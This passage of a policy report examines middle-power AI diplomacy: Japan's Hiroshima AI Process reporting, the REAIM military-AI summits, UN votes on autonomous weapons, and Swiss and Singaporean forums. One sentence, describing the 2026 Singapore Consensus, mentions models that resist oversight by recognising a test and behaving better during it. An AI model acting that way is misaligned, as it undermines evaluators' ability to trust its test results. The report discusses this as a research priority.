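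Legislating would expose Canada to US trade pressure. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study of submissions to US trade negotiators, in which ten American technology lobby groups made 260 complaints about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the most frequent targets. The centre thinks governments could begin with existing consumer protection, competition and human rights law, and could require audits in public contracts for AI. In a poll it cites, 85 per cent of Canadians wanted AI to be regulated, so voter opposition does not seem to be the main political obstacle.

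### The Hiroshima principles and code

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit of May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. The leaders published a code of conduct that October, two days before the Bletchley summit, and their digital ministers adopted the full package in December. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the package's two main parts. The Guiding Principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The Code of Conduct gives developers more detailed guidance through eleven actions, such as finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on them, marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, and helping to write technical standards. A company can follow the code without promising to stop at a particular level of risk, a promise the Seoul commitments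 asked for a few months later.

Later G7 presidencies kept working on the code, so it acquired a monitoring procedure, which many voluntary codes lack. Each presidency needs something to announce, and improving an existing scheme is easier than negotiating a new one. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 decided to monitor how companies applied the code and asked the OECD for help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. In May 2026, under the French presidency, the OECD launched a simpler second version.

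Participating organisations answer questions under seven headings, from risk identification to research and the wider public interest. The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. The OECD publishes the answers on its website but does not check them.

Japan has tried to extend the process beyond the G7's small membership by gathering a Friends Group of governments that support it. The group had 57 countries by January 2026, not far short of Finnemore and Sikkink's proposed tipping point. In March it met in Tokyo and adopted an action plan, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. But most of these governments host no frontier developer, so the number of companies that report is a better measure than the number of countries.

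### Who has reported

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's register listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 45 organisations.

| Based in | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 6 |

Holding the G7 presidency seems to help a country recruit organisations to report. No French organisation reported in the first year, but ten did in the year France chaired the G7 and the OECD presented the new version in Paris. They include the Paris transport operator RATP but not Mistral AI, the country's best-known developer. Japanese firms were the largest group in 2025.

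Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the first year's total modest for an initiative backed by the main G7 economies. The register also includes organisations the drafters probably did not have in mind, such as a Korean preparatory school that has reported twice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reported in 2025, so the framework reached most of the leading American developers. Meta helped shape the questionnaire but has not reported, and neither has xAI. Chinese companies could not take part under the original rules, which limited participation to organisations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation.

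In May 2026 more than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, and the OECD (2026) published their names. Fewer than half had reported by the end of November, and Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that had not. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but *Inside AI risk management* now gives the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

### What the reports reveal

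In the first round, the OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The OECD does not verify the organisations' answers, so this finding reflects only what they say they do.

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports and were more critical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some described a whole company and others mixed company policy with details of particular models, so a customer comparing two developers would often find that they had answered different questions. Most reports did not clearly separate companies' existing practices from those they were planning or trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show whether the tests worked.

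The answers lacked detail partly because many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which a company could answer with a simple yes. The developers of the largest models also relied heavily on policies and model documentation they had already published, and remained vague about how those policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues noted that the companies with the most scrutiny and the most staff to answer questions could, paradoxically, give less detail than smaller ones.

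In the second version, the OECD combined tick-box answers with written explanations and asked about AI agents directly. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* presents the first results. Of 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and the other six report none. Eight organisations assess the whole system around the model, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. Readers could not have counted the six so easily in the first round, and a customer or regulator could follow up on this gap.

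The OECD could make the reports more useful by scoring them, but companies dislike the idea. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, then showed a sample ranking at a meeting that most of them attended, where some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could drive companies away, and that reporting should earn credit for openness. Bogen and colleagues see a drawback to this approach. A careful developer gains less from reporting if outsiders cannot tell it from a careless one. This problem is hard to fix in a voluntary scheme because the companies with the most to lose from a comparison can leave.

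### Whose routine changed

The partnership that Canada founded gave experts a place to work together and produced reports for officials, but there is no clear case of a company changing how it tests or releases a model because of it. Its lasting effect is a larger OECD AI programme with more countries in it, which benefits Japan's code. Carney's speech changed the vocabulary of middle-power diplomacy but has so far had little effect on how anyone handles frontier AI.

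Japan's text changed a routine, though mainly for policy and compliance staff. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again by the end of November 2026. The wording test is easy to pass here because the companies are answering questions built around the code. Many interviewees told Ema and colleagues that preparing the report made departments coordinate and gave them a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments concerned, which suggests the work was new to them. But the interviewees had chosen to take part and were describing their own work, so they were likely to see some value in it.

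Other interviewees said they had mostly rearranged information that was already public. Ema and colleagues do not name these interviewees, but the description fits what Bogen and colleagues found in the reports from the largest developers, who could refer to their existing safety frameworks in their answers. Japan therefore seems to have influenced its own telecommunications and technology companies more than the American developers whose models prompted the process.

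## The Netherlands, South Korea and Austria: norms for military AI

Texts on civilian AI mostly cover what companies should do. Governments control armed forces, so when the United States or China endorses a text on military AI, it makes a promise about its own conduct. Middle powers have asked both countries for much the same promise several times since 2023, so the answers can be compared. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and then took the subject to the UN. Austria leads a narrower effort there on autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes as selecting and attacking targets based on sensor data rather than human input.

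### Three summits

The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. In a Call to Action, governments predicted that AI would "drastically impact the future of military operations" (quoted in Natorski). They asked states to use military AI in line with international law, keep humans responsible for it, and write national strategies, with each state deciding what its own would contain.

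South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, four months after its civilian AI summit. The resulting Blueprint for Action was more specific and called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a very sensitive subject.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, the organisers wanted to turn these principles into practice. The states endorsing *REAIM Pathways to Action*, a document from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, invite governments and others to test AI systems for defined uses, review new weapons for legality, train the people who operate them and keep audit trails. They suggest that each government appoint a chief responsible AI officer or an equivalent. They say that decision-support software should not replace human judgement, and that people rather than algorithms are responsible for the outcome.

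| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60, of more than 90 attending | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending; 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

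The endorsement counts for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A Reuters report in Dawn says China endorsed neither summit's text, but it describes the two texts as a single "blueprint for action", which was the name of the Seoul text alone. RSIS is therefore more likely to be right that China endorsed the text from The Hague.

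Thirty-five states signed the third text at the summit. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, which is still at least 15 fewer than at Seoul.

### The American declaration

On 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit, the US State Department presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. After consulting other governments, it issued a revised version with ten measures that November. These include reviewing AI weapons for legality, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, testing systems for "well-defined uses" and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Like the REAIM texts, the declaration is not legally binding. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia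 had not.

Although this declaration appeared at the Dutch summit, the Americans must have written most of it before they heard the discussion there. Much of the substance came from Pentagon policy, including ethical principles from 2020 and a directive on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had updated three weeks earlier. The Dutch invitation may have hastened the announcement, but it is very unlikely to have changed how the United States intended to use its weapons.

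"Pre-empted" is therefore the better word, at least for the content. Allies that wanted a more detailed standard than the Call to Action could get one from the United States before the middle powers had drafted theirs, and the endorsing states then met under US leadership. But the United States also endorsed the Dutch text, so it evidently did not see the two texts as incompatible.

Some of the American declaration's wording later appeared in the middle powers' texts. The declaration's first version called for "human control and involvement" in decisions on nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that passage in November 2023, but the Seoul Blueprint uses nearly the same words. The A Coruña text, like the American declaration, covers legal reviews, staff training and testing for defined uses. Some of this is standard military vocabulary. The United States declined to endorse the A Coruña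 text in 2026, even though it overlapped heavily with the American declaration.

### The votes at the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024. Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and they pass by majority vote, so no single state can block one. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. The second vote usually has a similar result.

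| Year | Subject and main request | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons: a report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons: talks in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2024 | Military AI: a report on states' views | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons: finish the elements of an instrument | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
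| 2025 | Military AI: a three-day exchange of views | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems: human control | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons: negotiate rules | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The clearest change in the series is the American reversal on military AI. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it a year later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, although the sponsors were asking for little more than a meeting. The full General Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against. The United Nations record doesn't list China among the opponents or abstainers, so China either voted for the text or did not vote. It had refused the same sponsors' document in Seoul and would soon refuse another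 in A Coruña.

The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first of its kind under UN auspices. The Netherlands and South Korea had thus moved the discussion of military AI from an invitation-based summit to a forum that includes every state, and kept it there despite American opposition.

### Austria and autonomous weapons

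Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts especially injurious or indiscriminate weapons. The parties decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule to prevent progress.

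Since 2023 Austria has gone each year to the General Assembly, where opposing states can be outvoted, and has gradually asked for more. Its 2025 resolution called on the parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The 2026 resolution asked for those negotiations. Support for the 2025 resolution dipped in the First Committee, probably mostly because of absences, since 164 states voted for it in the full Assembly a few weeks later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

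The United States supported the first two Austrian texts and opposed the next two. China abstained in 2023 and 2026. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, calls China's position calculated ambiguity. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which lets it avoid both committing now and joining the opponents.

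In September 2026 a Dutch-chaired expert group under the treaty reached consensus among 128 states on a text about autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states then proposed that the existing treaty's review conference in November open negotiations, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports. In October the United States, by contrast, had suggested a five-year process that would lead to a non-binding instrument.

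The conference gave an expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" the instrument instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Campaigners called this a watered-down mandate. The criticism is fair, since the great powers conceded nothing about their weapons and can block the result in 2028. But the sponsors got a mandate to produce a text, and a term of two years instead of five, which the United States and Russia could have blocked but did not.

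Austria and its partners could leave the consensus forum, as Canada did over landmines. The 163 votes are well above the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed. But many of the states that cast them would not have to give up any weapons if they signed a treaty, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers opposed to regulation. A treaty without those producers would repeat the main weakness of the mine ban. However, France, a major arms producer, joined 50 states in October in calling human control over the use of force urgent.

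### Why support for the summits fell

Judging by the UN votes, governments had not lost interest in military AI. Two months before the A Coruña summit, 167 of them supported a resolution by the two countries that founded REAIM. RSIS questions whether the UN process drew support away from the summits, since the same two countries sponsored both. It attributes part of the fall in support to momentum lost when the third summit, planned for 2025, was delayed.

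Some governments probably declined to sign because the text was more demanding. Reuters reported unease among some of them even though the document was not binding, and keeping audit trails is more work for a defence ministry than writing a strategy. But the demands are soft, since endorsing states are to "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" clear chains of command, and share information only "where consistent with national security". An expert commission linked to the summits had made five core recommendations, and RSIS finds only two of them in the text. The organisers left out the three hardest: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. They also dropped the Seoul text's passage on nuclear weapons, so the new text asked for less than its predecessor on the subject that nuclear-armed states guard most closely.

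Austria's resolutions also weaken this explanation, because support for them held steady as Austria asked for more. The comparison is imperfect, since a government can vote for negotiations without changing anything in its own army.

*The change of administration in Washington* explains the American record best. Under President Biden, the United States endorsed both REAIM texts and voted for the UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. Under President Trump, it declined or opposed every text in the tables. American influence may also have discouraged other countries from endorsing. Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to several delegates at A Coruña, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American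 protection against Russia, are missing from Spain's list of endorsers. These four also left the mine-ban treaty, so they may instead be wary of any limit on their armed forces, though Finland, which left it too, endorsed the text.

American politics cannot explain why China withheld its endorsement at Seoul, since Biden was still president. China may have objected to the nuclear passage in the Seoul text, but it did not endorse the 2026 text either, and the organisers had left nuclear weapons out of that one.

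The use of military AI in war gives governments a reason to avoid restrictions, because an army that already depends on a system has more to lose from them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, felt this pressure too. In remarks carried by The Sun, he said Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. But war does not explain the timing of the fall well. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year before the Hague summit, and it opposed Austria's resolution from the start. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any state to avoid restrictions, endorsed the A Coruña text.

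### Signatures that cost nothing

The A Coruña text sets no deadlines and requires no reports from the states that endorse it. Outsiders could see which companies had published a safety framework after Seoul or answered the questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, but they have no similar way to tell whether a defence ministry has acted on a REAIM text. The United States could leave the series in 2026 as easily as it had joined in 2023.

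RSIS treats endorsements as a measure of how much states support limits on military AI. The American record suggests that they also reflect a government's attitude toward multilateral texts and their sponsors. The United States changed its position on endorsement even though much of what states were asked to endorse stayed the same and matched practices it had recommended to others. China's 2023 endorsement is similarly weak evidence of restraint, since it required no visible change and China did not repeat it.

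Governments become more careful when a text covers weapons that they or their allies have. In 2025 the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Only 118 states voted for this, 49 fewer than for the resolution on military AI in general, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. These governments may well intend to keep humans in charge of their nuclear weapons, as the United States urged in early 2023, but they would not support the Assembly's demand to do so. Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, then endorsed the A Coruña text, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

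## Switzerland and Singapore: neutral hosts between Washington and Beijing

The third summit on military AI asked more of governments than the first and attracted fewer signatures. Neither the United States nor China endorsed its text. In their AI diplomacy, Switzerland and Singapore have mostly tried instead to offer a meeting place that Americans and Chinese will both use, and until recently they asked very little of either side.

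Allies of the United States find it harder to act as neutral hosts. Britain brought China to the Bletchley summit but later did not sign the Nordic call for control of frontier AI, perhaps to protect its early access to American models. A government that relies on Washington for technology or defence has to consider how Washington will view each invitation to Beijing, and Beijing has reason to distrust an agenda written by an American ally. A host that belongs to neither camp can bring the two sides together before they agree on anything and invite them back after a quarrel. Switzerland is permanently neutral. Singapore has no such status, and at Seoul it signed the leaders' declaration alongside the United States when China did not, but it keeps close ties with both countries.

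Switzerland and Singapore can't demand much of participants because they need both the United States and China to attend. If either host proposed a rule that one of those powers disliked, that power could stay away, and the meeting would lose its main attraction, the presence of both. Canada could write a demanding landmine treaty because it was willing to finish without the United States.

Demand for neutral ground has probably grown, because both great powers are forming their own international groups. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Several experts at a dialogue that month worried that the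 two groups would reinforce the tendency to treat AI governance as a contest between two camps.

### An agreement among scientists

On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore for a day to discuss research on AI safety. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised the meeting, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan the meeting, had criticised the Paris statement. He told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

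The result was a list of research topics, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was written. A planning committee of eight academics wrote a first draft, using the International AI Safety Report and research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British testing institute and others. The participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the drafters tried to keep the points on which a wide range of them agreed. Divisive proposals were unlikely to survive this process, so the text records where researchers already agreed and did not require anyone to compromise.

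Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026. The two lists of contributors show who was willing to take part.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented at the meeting | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 people, 2 of them from Chinese institutions | 14 people, 5 of them from Chinese institutions |
| American-owned AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
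| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Other Chinese institutions (examples) | Tsinghua University, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

The contributors took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers, so the first meeting was less official than Euronews made it sound when it wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" attended. The only American government body on the 2025 list is New York City's technology office. Individual participation explains much of Singapore's success, because researchers at Tsinghua and OpenAI can agree on what to study without asking Beijing or Washington for permission. It also means that neither government has endorsed anything. On the four-level scale, scientists' attendance does not count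 even as attendance by their state.

The most interesting change in the second edition is the arrival of Chinese companies. Alibaba had never signed the Seoul commitments, but one of its employees contributed to the Singapore text, as did two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute. Contributing to a research agenda commits a company to much less than promising to withhold a dangerous model, so Alibaba's involvement is weak evidence that it would now accept the Seoul terms.

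### What the consensus puts first

The first edition sorts research topics into three groups without ranking them. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves. Song and colleagues leave out research on AI policy, on which Americans and Chinese would have disagreed more.

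They justify cooperation between rivals by pointing to "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, since any crash hurts confidence in flying. AI developers could similarly share risk thresholds or verification methods and lose little by it. The argument works better for methods than for findings. A government that learns how well a foreign model breaks into computer networks also learns about a rival's offensive power, which the rival may prefer to keep secret.

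The second edition comes closer to setting priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, single out three kinds of research as critical, though they do not put the three in order:

- They want better ways to prevent and withstand misuse, especially cyberattacks and AI-generated sexual abuse material.
- They want safeguards for open-weight models, which they estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.
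- They want tests and controls that still work on models that resist oversight, for instance by recognising a test and behaving better during it.

The second item has some value as evidence because five of the fourteen steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, and they endorsed a priority that is inconvenient for Chinese developers, who rely heavily on open-weight releases. The third is about as inconvenient for American laboratories, since Bengio and colleagues also call for secure access for independent testers.

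They also added a fourth group of topics, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It includes fixing software vulnerabilities faster, screening synthetic DNA orders and shared incident reporting. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and making sure that people can interrupt it. The report also compares these principles with existing rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, which makes it more useful to a regulator than the main text.

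### Who has used it

There is little evidence so far that the consensus has redirected money or staff. In the second edition, a year after the first, Bengio and colleagues still express a "hope" that it will inform research funding. Staff of the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean testing institutes contributed to the first edition, so the institutes' programmes may well resemble the consensus. But the drafters started from published agendas, including the British institute's, so any resemblance could simply mean that they copied the institutes.

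Singapore has the strongest motive to use the consensus. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the agency that organised the meeting recommend the consensus as a common language for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Singapore chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance. On the day the second meeting opened, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, which the AI Verify Foundation (2026) calls the first of its kind in Asia. Independent testing is one of the priorities in the consensus, but it is also a business that a trading city would like to attract, so Singapore might have created the programme without the consensus.

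Bengio and colleagues point to a more basic limit, which is that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Incentives and accountability are policy matters, and Singapore had left policy out of the consensus in order to reach agreement.

### What Geneva inherits from New Delhi

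Switzerland will host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, taking over from India, which held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, far more than in Paris. The New Delhi summit was also the first in the series open to people without an invitation. It took place a few weeks after Carney's speech at Davos and raised the prospect of middle powers reshaping the global AI order.

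Alanoca and Okolo saw the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the Paris summit, with a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI champions. They also reported complaints by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended, and that the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The timing should matter to any host that wants to attract both great powers, because the Lunar New Year is one of the least convenient times for Chinese delegates.

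Anton Leicht, an analyst who doubts that middle powers can bind Washington, predicts in *What AI Summits Are For* that the United States and China will govern frontier AI themselves and resist any outside attempt to set its pace. Writing on the way to the New Delhi summit, he thought it could still be useful if governments compared national strategies and struck narrow deals there. Singapore planned to use the summit in a similar way, by announcing its second meeting on safety research, according to its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

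### The plans for June 2027

The Geneva AI Summit is planned for 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, so it has no results yet. In June 2025, the Swiss government first said it intended to host the summit, and President Guy Parmelin confirmed this in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that he called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" and that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

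The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Hardly any government could object to either. The second returns safety to a summit's headline aims, but it concerns how people use AI, whereas the Bletchley agenda concerned the most capable models and the companies that build them. The August announcement does not mention frontier models. In February, Parmelin said the summit would highlight international law and fundamental rights (Lokmat Times, *Switzerland to host next AI Summit in Geneva in 2027*), but neither is among the priorities.

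The Swiss also plan a modest summit, whose main event should cost about 6 million francs. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* says heads of state and government will not meet there, to save money. This suits a neutral host, because no one can judge the summit by whether the American or Chinese president came. But ministers usually have less authority than leaders to make promises, so this may limit what the summit can achieve. The government wants companies to help pay and says sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. Its delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, ran the particle physics laboratory CERN for ten years.

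The summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, an annual event that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, organises with Switzerland. NDTV (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, described AI for Good as a place to demonstrate practical uses of AI. The pairing should make it easier for officials from poorer countries to attend both events, since they would have to pay for only one trip. It also carries a risk, because almost half the speakers at AI for Good in 2025 came from technology companies, according to Alanoca and Okolo.

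A neutral venue does not guarantee balanced influence either. The ITU writes technical standards, and in July 2026 it hosted the launch of an international effort to develop shared tests for AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also joined the Singapore process, leads this work. A new ITU group on AI in robots also has Chinese leadership. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. If standards for testing models come out of Geneva, the countries that sent people to write them will have shaped them most.

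### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Geneva also hosted the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at Palexpo on 6 and 7 July 2026. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and the Dialogue for governments to discuss it. Both originated in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society.

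El Salvador and Estonia chaired the forum. Neither is neutral between the great powers, since Estonia belongs to NATO and El Salvador had joined Pax Silica less than two weeks earlier. The forum's neutrality comes from its universal membership, so the chairs' alliances matter less than they would at a summit that one country convenes.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". This counts as attending on the four-level scale, though she ranked far below the vice president, who had gone to Paris. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched that month, although American executives sit on it. The commission's first priority is bringing 2.2 billion people online.

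Governments had expressed similar priorities before the Dialogue began. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most states worry more about being left behind by AI than about losing control of it, so a forum that includes every state will tend to spend less time on frontier risk than a small summit does.

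Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, chair the 40-member panel. In their preliminary report, they estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. They found that the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. They also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. They declined to recommend any policy, saying that this would politicise the panel. Their caution resembles Singapore's, and it leaves governments to decide how to respond to a danger that the panel calls urgent to understand.

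Experts at the July dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw international forums converging on a shared list of AI risks. Part of the reason is that Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee in Singapore, where the drafters used the Safety Report as a main source. This overlap makes the agreement between the three texts less impressive, though many other people contributed to each.

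The Dialogue's main product was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains how small coalitions could work on one problem, such as detecting deepfakes, and offer their standards to everyone else. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports. Chatham House thinks this could reduce friction among countries outside the great-power contest but cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

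UN officials have been just as frank. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the AI for Good audience that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current climate. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years. The Geneva summit opens a month after that session, so Switzerland could use it to continue the Dialogue's unfinished work if governments do not renew the mandate.

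### Singapore starts to ask

In the autumn of 2026 Singapore began to act less as a host and more as an advocate for AI safeguards. It joined the Nordic call for control of frontier AI and was the only Asian country among the first signatories, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 27 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, a type of treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. He added that countries might need an institution to set technical standards, as the ITU does, and verify compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according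 to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

Singapore has tried to make these requests easy for the great powers to accept. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that Balakrishnan said it was too late to call a halt, given the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake, and suggested starting with scientific cooperation. Three days earlier, Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, had addressed a forum whose organisers promote ties between Singapore and China. "The point is not to make every country regulate AI in the same way", he said, in remarks published in The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). He wanted common ground on evaluation and incident reporting, and communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense".

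Tan also wanted countries to agree on when a model has become capable enough to need extra safeguards. Governments had set themselves much the same task in Seoul but did not complete it in Paris. Shared incident reports would cause a great power some embarrassment, but an agreed threshold could force its companies to delay a product, and verification would let foreigners check whether they had. A neutral host normally avoids making such requests. Singapore held its second meeting of scientists four months before it made them, so it is still unclear whether Chinese and American researchers will come as readily now that the country is promoting a treaty.

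## Finland and Norway: the call for control of frontier AI

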